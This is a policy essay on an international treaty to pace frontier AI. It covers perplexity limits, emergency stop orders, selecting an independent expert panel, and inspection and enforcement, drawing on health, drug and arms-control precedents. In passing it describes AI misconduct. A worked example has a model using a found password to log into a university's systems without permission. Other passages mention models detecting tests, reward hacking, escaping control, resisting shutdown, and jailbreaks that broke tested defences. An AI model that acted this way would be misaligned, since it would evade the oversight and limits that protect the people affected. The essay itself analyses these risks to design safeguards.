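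Pachocki expected major new abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Developers would agree on a "first limit", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on how far AI may exceed people, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

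Perplexity has an advantage over computation because it also falls when a company finds a better way to train. It can also serve as a trigger during training, since the loss falls as a run proceeds and inspectors could stop the run at the limit. Developers might reach the limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a developer would cross Pachocki's whole window in about seven weeks.

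But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss does not depend on this second stage. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning and leave them time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning has its own safety problems, since a model may learn to earn the reward without doing what people wanted.

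A limit on loss could miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's own GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica noted. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) gives the losses as about 0.90 for both, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, which scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

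A limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the leading companies' models follow the pattern Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The limit might slow progress by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage would put more effort into the second.

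Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the other splits it into 320 and has a loss of 0.625. Only the second would be past Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. An inspector could correct for this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

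Cheating is a harder problem. A company facing a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name such a party.

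A treaty body could be that third party. Perplexity seems most useful as one of several triggers, any of which would bring in the inspectors. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a stop order, because a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build the more dangerous model.

### Who declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the best-known emergency trigger. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, a government that detects an unusual outbreak asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

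The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government, and if the two do not agree within 48 hours, the matter still goes to a committee of outside experts. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision.

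In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited to declare one. The committee ended its first meeting on 23 January, and he declared the emergency on 30 January. In that week, confirmed cases rose from 581 to more than 7,800.

Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a disease related to smallpox, without the committee's agreement. The committee advised against a declaration in June 2022, and when it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Tedros made the declaration two days later, by which time more than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease and five had died. He argued that it was spreading quickly in new ways that scientists understood too little. Opponents pointed out that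 most cases were mild and among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. The emergency ended in May 2023, after about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. Nobody can tell from these numbers who was right, because nobody knows how the outbreak would have gone without the declaration.

The old regulations had only one level of alarm, which covered both mpox and Covid-19. Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for most states (governments could opt out). The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, overwhelmed health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these conditions, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The disease must also require faster and fairer international action involving the whole of government and society.

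One official can hold this power partly because it is weak. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which states may ignore and which expire after three months unless he renews them. States would be less willing to let one official close a factory. If a drafter wants both speed and binding force, the official's own order should last only until the rest of the panel can vote.

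The US government showed in June 2026 how fast a state with binding powers can act. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had described a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to models and had disclaimed any licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

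Export-control law did not require the department to show that the models had crossed a published safety threshold. It also exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Developers could therefore learn little from the episode about how to avoid the next withdrawal. A single government can work this way for a time, but China and the United States seem unlikely to accept orders made this way by an international panel.

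### When restrictions end

An expiry date makes a restriction easier to accept, but it also shifts the burden of proof from the developer to the experts. If a stop order lapses after thirty days, as emergency changes do in the 2025 draft, a developer required to prove safety can say nothing and wait. The experts then have to persuade governments to continue the order, using whatever evidence they have. One remedy is to extend the order by a day for each day the developer is late with evidence.

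For the treaty's permanent limits, thirty days is far too short. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most have fixed terms or let states leave. A fixed term is simple to verify, but it ends the limits whether or not the danger has passed, and developers who expect that end can prepare for it. Larsen and colleagues describe a similar problem, an "overhang" of better methods that companies have discovered but not used. A leak or a sudden end to the limits could release years of progress at once.

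Finke would rather lift limits when people are better prepared for the risks, and considers leaving that judgment to a council of AI safety experts. The council might estimate how likely unrestricted development is to cause a catastrophe within, say, 25 years. Governments may distrust its verdict even if they think its members are competent and honest. One government may worry most about mass unemployment and another about an AI escaping control, and the council may weigh these dangers differently. All the governments may also be more cautious than the council, or less cautious. In each case they would be bound by the council's attitude to risk, which might keep them from joining.

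The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether testers can make a model produce dangerous instructions. Even this can be hard to establish. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone breaking its defences on all ten test cases. In a challenge open to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had lifted its limits after the first result would have been relying on defences that could be broken.

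Wilson suggests banning certain engineered viruses until experts can prove that a vaccine works against them. But the surest way to test the vaccine is to make the virus. Unless the ban exempted a few laboratories, the condition for lifting it might never be met.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. This lets governments decide how much risk to accept, but it favours those who want no limits, since they apparently need only reject every proposal until the agreement expires. A drafter who worries more about catastrophe than delay could reverse the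 default and keep the limits until the parties agree to lift them.

Either way, lifting limits in steps is safer. When the parties to the treaty on endangered species relax a ban on commercial trade in a species, they first move the species to a less strict list and watch what happens before removing it altogether. A compute limit could triple, with a year of observation before the next increase.

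### A sample clause

Here is how an emergency trigger for AI might read. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. The panel may order a developer to stop training, using or supplying an AI model, or to restrict its use, if there are reasonable grounds for concern that the model could cause a global catastrophe or help someone to cause one.
2. Reasonable grounds exist only if both of these conditions hold:
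   - the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, or the model does as well on the annex's capability tests as models above that limit; and
   - the model has entered a computer system without permission, or has given novices substantial help towards a biological or chemical weapon in a test listed in the annex, or the developer has refused to let inspectors test it.
3. The panel must choose the mildest order that contains the danger, and must consider the harm that the order itself could do.
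4. An order needs the votes of two thirds of the panel. Until the panel can meet, its chair may issue an order for up to 72 hours.
5. The panel must publish its reasons within two days of the vote, without details that would help someone do harm.
6. The order ends thirty days after the vote unless the parties confirm it. It lasts one day longer for each day that the developer is late with evidence, up to thirty extra days.
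7. The panel must lift the order early if the developer shows that the model meets the safety standard in the annex.

Suppose a company has trained a model using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and supplies it to businesses. On day 1, a copy working for a delivery firm finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a university's computers. The university notices, and the company reports the incident that evening. Both conditions in paragraph 2 hold. If the treaty relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the panel could do nothing.

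On day 2 the chair orders the company to disconnect every copy of the model from the internet. A complete stop would be harsher than necessary, because a disconnected model cannot log in to a stranger's computers. On day 4 the panel meets, and nine of its twelve members vote to continue the order, which is now due to end on day 34. The panel asks for the model's full records by day 7.

The panel publishes its reasons on day 6. A group of hospitals complains that their doctors use the model to read scans and that the order has created a backlog. Under paragraph 3 the panel has to take the complaint seriously, and it lets the hospitals connect the model to their own closed network.

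The records arrive on day 9, two days late, so the order will now last until day 36. They contain no instruction from any person to use the password. Inspectors give the model 1,000 similar tasks, and by day 13 it has used a password without permission in four of them. The company retrains the model.

On day 26 the new version completes 3,000 tasks without a violation, just enough to meet the annex's requirement of 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a thousand. Two members object that the model may have recognised the test. This is a reasonable fear, since Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. The standard itself is also a problem, because if customers give the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below one in a thousand would still allow almost a thousand break-ins daily.

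Under paragraph 7, the panel must still lift the order on day 27. It can ask for a stricter standard for the next model, but it cannot keep this one disconnected by changing the test after the developer has passed it.

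## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

In that example, nine of the panel's twelve members voted to keep the model offline, one more than the eight votes the order needed. If two of the nine had judged the danger differently, the chair's temporary order would have expired after 72 hours. Well-informed people disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that governments can settle many cases in advance by choosing the members.

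### How far experts disagree

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited 80 experts, many of whom study AI, biology or nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. These were the median estimates.

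| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens kill at least a tenth of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Part of the gap may come from who chooses to study catastrophes. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

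The evidence doesn't show which group forecasts better. When the institute checked the short-term questions in 2025, the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

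Later surveys found similar disagreement. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave it at least a 10% chance. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. All these surveys predate 2026, and researchers might answer differently now.

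Suppose half of the world's qualified experts are worried enough to vote for a particular stop order. If governments drew twelve of them at random, the order would get the eight votes it needs 19% of the time. If they drew from a group in which 70% were worried, it would pass 72% of the time, and if only 30% were worried, it would pass 1% of the time. A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but not the influence of the group it is drawn from. With forty members and the same two-thirds rule, the order would pass about 2% of the time if half the group were worried, and still about 70% of the time if 70% were.

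Drafters can't remove this influence, but they can stop one camp from controlling the list. Reserving some seats for people with good forecasting records and others for specialists in the technology would make sense, since neither group has earned the right to decide alone.

### A panel that decides and a panel that advises

Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, each government sends the International Narcotics Control Board a yearly estimate of how much morphine and other controlled drugs its hospitals and laboratories will need. The estimate limits how much the country may make and import. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one. Under a 1972 amendment, the Board can also publish its own estimate when it disagrees with a government's. If a country's imports exceed the limit, the Board can notify the other parties, which must then stop exporting the drug to it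 for the rest of the year, with exceptions such as supplies essential for treating the sick.

The Board, which now has thirteen members, has made these operational decisions since 1968, and earlier boards did similar work under the League of Nations. The United Nations calls the Board "independent" and "quasi-judicial". Its members serve part-time. They meet a few times a year in closed session (UN News, 2007), and the staff in Vienna prepare the decisions. This schedule is fast enough for yearly estimates, but a panel that may have to stop a training run would need full-time members.

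The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and no day-to-day authority over AI risks. It is a useful example because it is new and governments had to decide who counts as an independent expert on AI.

| | Narcotics Control Board | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes members | World Health Organization (3 seats), governments (10 seats) | Secretary-General, after an open call |
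| Who appoints them | UN Economic and Social Council, by secret ballot | General Assembly, in one vote on the whole list |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Three years, all ending on the same day |
| Pay | One dollar a year | None |
| Rule for contested decisions | Two thirds of all members for action against a state | "Broad consensus", with no stated threshold |
| Removal | Nine members recommend it, then the Council decides | The founding resolution has no rule |

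### Nominations and elections

The Board's three reserved seats are for people with medical, pharmacological or pharmaceutical experience, according to the United Nations' *Information note*. These seats keep some medical knowledge on the Board however governments vote. When Mariângela Simão of Brazil resigned from one of them in March 2025, her successor also had to come from the World Health Organization's nominees (United Nations, 2025).

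The other ten seats are more political. In 2016 at least twelve government nominees competed for five of them in two rounds of secret balloting (IDPC's *Elections at ECOSOC 5th April 2016* (2016)). One winner, David Johnson, had run the US State Department's bureau for fighting drugs. A former official may know the subject well and still decide independently, but governments are unlikely to nominate people who oppose their policies. In 1970 the Council created a committee to examine candidates, but its members were thirteen states, including the United States and the Soviet Union (ECOSOC's *Procedure for the election of members of the International Narcotics Control Board* (1970)).

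Anyone could apply to the AI panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*), and the Secretary-General chose forty candidates. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer and barred UN employees from serving.

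The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine supported the panel but not its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not oppose him and still vote for the others.

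A vote on each name would have let governments block a candidate with a serious conflict of interest, but it would also have encouraged them to trade votes and to punish scientists for their views or nationality. As a compromise, governments could vote on the list as a whole, but any state could first challenge a candidate by stating its grounds to a small committee of retired judges and scientists. If the committee also published a short reason for each choice, that would address part of the American complaint.

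Nationality is also a weak guide to an expert's knowledge and loyalties. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, the maximum allowed, but at least eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, including those from Iran, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. This may be unavoidable when so much AI research happens in a few countries. A drafter who wants the panel to understand conditions in Senegal should require some members to have worked there recently.

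### Officials and civil society

Wilson would include government officials and civil-society representatives alongside the scientists. Wilson cites an argument by George Annas and colleagues that only a globally representative body should decide whether to change the human species, because the decision is inherently democratic.

A mixed membership would be risky on a panel that issues orders. Suppose the twelve members are eight independent specialists, two officials who follow instructions from their governments and two campaigners with a duty to advocate the public's position. A stop order needs eight votes. Without adding any evidence, the officials and campaigners could change the number of specialists needed from four, if they all support the order, to all eight, if they all oppose it.

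The UN panel offers a better way to widen the membership. It includes the journalist Maria Ressa, a philosopher and a scholar of children's rights. Their concerns differ from those of the computer scientists, but they have all promised not to take instructions from anyone.

Wilson's proposal also makes most sense if the experts have to choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. If governments write that level into the annex, campaigners should make their main contribution in the debate over the annex. On individual permits, civil-society groups could have the right to submit evidence and request a second vote, and officials could advise on national law, but neither would vote.

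### Terms and pay

Renewable terms give governments influence over members. *INCB elections at ECOSOC* (Hallam, 2019) reports that the Narcotics Control Board's sitting president, Viroj Sumyai of Thailand, lost his seat in 2019, as did members from Colombia and China, although another Colombian won a seat in the same election. The ballot is secret, so nobody can show that any of them lost for displeasing a government, but any member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing one. The European Court of Human Rights had the same problem, and in 2010 its member states replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms.

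A nine-year term is too long for AI, since someone who knew the field well in 2017 could easily be out of date today. A single six-year term, with a third of the members leaving every two years, would be a reasonable compromise. Staggering the terms would also prevent governments from replacing the whole panel at once. This could happen to the UN panel, because all forty terms end on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly may also decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel should continue.

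The 1961 convention entitles members of the Narcotics Control Board to adequate pay, but in 2002 the General Assembly cut it to one dollar a year. A UN official said in February that the AI panel's members would be unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026). Unpaid members need another employer, which is usually how conflicts of interest arise. Paying twelve full-time members $500,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Some AI researchers earn far more, but members could live on that salary without consulting for the companies they regulate.

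### The flu advisers of 2009

In 2004 the WHO published guidance on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a flu pandemic. Governments bought large stocks of the antivirals Tamiflu and Relenza, and Britain had spent about £560 million on them by 2013. When a new strain, swine flu, spread in 2009, the WHO declared a pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee. It kept the members' names secret, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure.

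The strain was milder than many people had feared. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ that three scientists who had helped write the 2004 guidance had taken fees from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which sold the drugs. The scientists had declared such ties in other publications, but the WHO had not published them with the guidance. The WHO finally released the names of the committee's members in August, when it declared the pandemic over, and several of them also had links to industry.

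The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from 47 countries, had already complained in June of "grave shortcomings" in transparency. A second inquiry, under the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy and the weak rules on conflicts of interest. The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members.

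The advice may have been sound, but the WHO could not easily prove it once journalists had found the payments. The secrecy meant to protect the committee made its members look guilty. An AI panel that shut down a popular product would face the same suspicion within hours.

### Experts who work for AI companies

The UN panel has better conflict-of-interest rules than the WHO had in 2009, but they are still thin. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. The United Nations then changed the wording to require disclosure, including after appointment, and the General Assembly kept the change. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, and it doesn't specify what happens when a member has a conflict.

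Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments argued over how independent the panel should be from states but broadly agreed to protect it from big technology companies. Yet four of the forty members have their main jobs at such companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The panel has therefore accepted conflicts of interest without gaining anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies that matter most.

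Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no published declarations for individual members. They also thought the panel's focus on frontier AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but without an account of how the panel chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether it chose them by judgment or out of habit.

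The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a British newspaper's investigation had linked the panel to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties could in principle bias a member in either direction, since some donors who invested in AI companies also pay for research on the dangers of AI.

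A panel that excluded everyone with a connection to the industry might not understand what it regulates. Much of the latest information about frontier models belongs to the companies, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The United Nations University (2025) advised scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, though doing both is difficult. In one of its policies, IAP, a network of science academies, rejects rigid rules because the most competent people often hold several posts.

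Flexible rules may suit a panel that writes reports, but they are much riskier for one that can stop a product, because a single vote could change a company's value by billions of dollars. Several remedies are possible, and some work better than others.

Experts should declare their interests publicly, which takes little effort. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, according to Tucker and colleagues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The panel approved its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after its founding (IPCC 2024). Public disclosure lets outsiders discount a member's opinion, but it doesn't remove the member's conflict of interest.

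Recusal, in which a member with an interest in a decision sits it out, works badly in an industry with so few companies. An order against Google helps Microsoft and Meta, so employees of all three have an interest in it. If four of twelve members came from AI companies, all four would have to sit out almost every important case. If decisions needed two thirds of all twelve members, the other eight would then have to be unanimous. The treaty could avoid this by requiring two thirds of only the members entitled to vote on the case.

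A ban on current employees and shareholders is simpler and probably better. Former employees could join after a waiting period, during which they would have to sell their shares. Two years is common in government, but someone who left a laboratory in 2024 and waited that long would have missed several generations of models. With a one-year wait, members' knowledge would be more current, and they could be barred for longer from cases about their former employer. Members also need a waiting period between the end of their term and a job in the industry, or they might go easy on a future employer.

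Enough experts may be willing to accept such terms. The UK's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. Current employees could still testify to the panel about their systems, with penalties for misleading it, but they would not vote.

Academic scientists can be biased too. Wilson notes that researchers who assess their own work may be swayed by money, ambition or rivalry with other teams. CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider, let its own scientists assess whether the machine was dangerous. They found no significant risk, while some outside experts thought there was at least a little risk.

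### Votes and dissents

The 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't see which points are in dispute or how many members disagree. In February, Britain had asked the panel to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

Even a report for governments can be more open. The rules for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allowed dissenting views in the text. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative used this rule to complain that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative".

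The 1961 drug convention has stricter rules for action against a state. Such a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the whole Narcotics Control Board, or nine of its thirteen members, so an absence counts as a vote against. If the Board publishes a decision that was not unanimous, it must state the minority's views. An AI panel could copy both rules. A company that lost nine to three would learn which arguments came closest to succeeding, and governments deciding whether to confirm the order would know how sure the experts were.

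Publishing the names of dissenters can endanger members who need their government's support. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer to governments through reappointment, and published individual votes. The EU's Court of Justice has renewable terms, so it publishes no dissents. A panel whose members serve a single term could name dissenters more safely, although a scientist from an authoritarian country might still be punished for a vote after going home.

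### Removing a member

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. In 2000 the member states unanimously re-elected him for a term ending in May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and asked him to resign, but he refused. Bustani believed the real reason for the request was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there would have complicated the American case for war.

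In March the United States asked the organisation's executive council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, but needed two thirds of the council's 41 members. The United States then called a special conference of all the parties, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the conference removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were 87% of the votes cast, but only a third of the organisation's 145 members. If the conference had needed two thirds of all members, the United States would have needed 49 more votes.

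Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The organisation argued that the tribunal had no power over a political decision by states. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside. It held that the head of an international organisation could not be independent if governments could dismiss that person at will. Bustani received his lost salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. He did not get the job back, and by then another Director-General had been in office for a year.

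The Narcotics Control Board has a safer procedure. Governments can dismiss a member only if nine of the thirteen members recommend it, and only if the person no longer meets the convention's standards of competence and impartiality. This prevents a single hostile government or colleague from removing a member, but members may protect a colleague who should be dismissed.

For an AI panel, a drafter could list a few grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct, a hidden interest, long absence or illness, and exclude disagreement with a member's decisions. A tribunal would establish the facts, and removal would then require the votes of two thirds of all parties. While the case was pending, the member could be suspended from voting but keep the salary, so that someone who had taken a bribe could not go on deciding cases. To stop governments from using suspension to win a close vote, only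 the tribunal should be able to order it, and a substitute chosen in advance should take the seat.

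## Inspection, enforcement and money

A panel of independent experts still has to find out what AI companies and laboratories are doing, which some of them will have reasons to hide. The panel also needs a way to respond when a company or government refuses to cooperate, and enough money that no single funder can shut it down.

### Declarations and routine inspections

Inspection usually starts with a declaration. Each government lists what it has, and inspectors check the list. For AI, the list would cover chips, data centres and large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its user. If 2,000 chips left a factory and only 1,900 appear in declarations, inspectors can ask about the missing 100 before they have found a secret data centre. Biology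 has no such system, because the protocol that would have created one failed in 2001.

A company can also break a rule without noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. An inspector who sent a few test questions through each of the company's platforms might have found it within weeks.

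Inspectors can check a random sample instead of everything. If 1% of the entries in a training log are false, a random check of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the inspectors must still recognise that it is false. Laboratories are harder to check because there are so many. With 1,000 laboratories and 50 random visits a year, a laboratory that cheats has a 5% chance of being visited in any one year and a 23% chance over five years.

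The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a company gains G by cheating, but loses the gain and pays a penalty P if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. Cheating is profitable on average unless P is at least G(1 − p)/p. For a gain of $1 billion, the penalty would have to be at least $19 billion if p is 5%, but only $1 billion if p is 50%. Few governments would let an international panel impose a $19 billion penalty, so the panel would have to catch a large share of the cheats.

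### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover declared sites, so a government can avoid them by doing banned work elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

The accusing government sends its request for an inspection to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who must give the accused government at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's executive council votes, within 12 hours of receiving the request, to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41 governments.

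The accused government must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and let them in within 108 hours. It can cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate over which rooms they see, but it must then try to show in some other way that it is hiding nothing forbidden. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless the government agrees to extend it.

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the suspect could claim to have been cleared. The accuser might also have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and could expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions in private, and each year without a challenge makes it harder to request the first one. The United States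 has also weakened its commitment through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

The timetable is too slow for AI because up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Traces of a nerve agent can survive five days of cleaning, but a developer can move a two-terabyte model to another country in less than half an hour over an ordinary ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors would therefore need logs that the developer cannot alter, copied continuously to a place outside its control.

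Treaty drafters could give inspectors an annual quota, so that an inspection doesn't imply an accusation. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without giving a reason. Together they made 328 before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. An AI panel could have a similar quota for each country with large data centres, and keep challenge inspections for emergencies.

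### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used its inspectors' findings to build international pressure. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, check cameras and seals, and wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up a few particles of uranium. If they find a discrepancy, the case can move through five steps.

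1. The inspectors report to headquarters, and the agency asks the government to explain.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.
3. The Board calls on the government to put things right.
4. The Board decides by majority whether the state has broken its agreement. It doesn't need proof of a bomb. It can also act when the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone into weapons.
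5. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Experts control the first two steps and governments control the rest.

In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at places the government had never declared, and spent years asking where the particles came from. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in "non-compliance", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Nineteen governments voted for the finding, three voted against and eleven abstained. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

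Iran then suspended cooperation. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of this uranium but did not go to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

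The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight abstentions. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the council first ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions.

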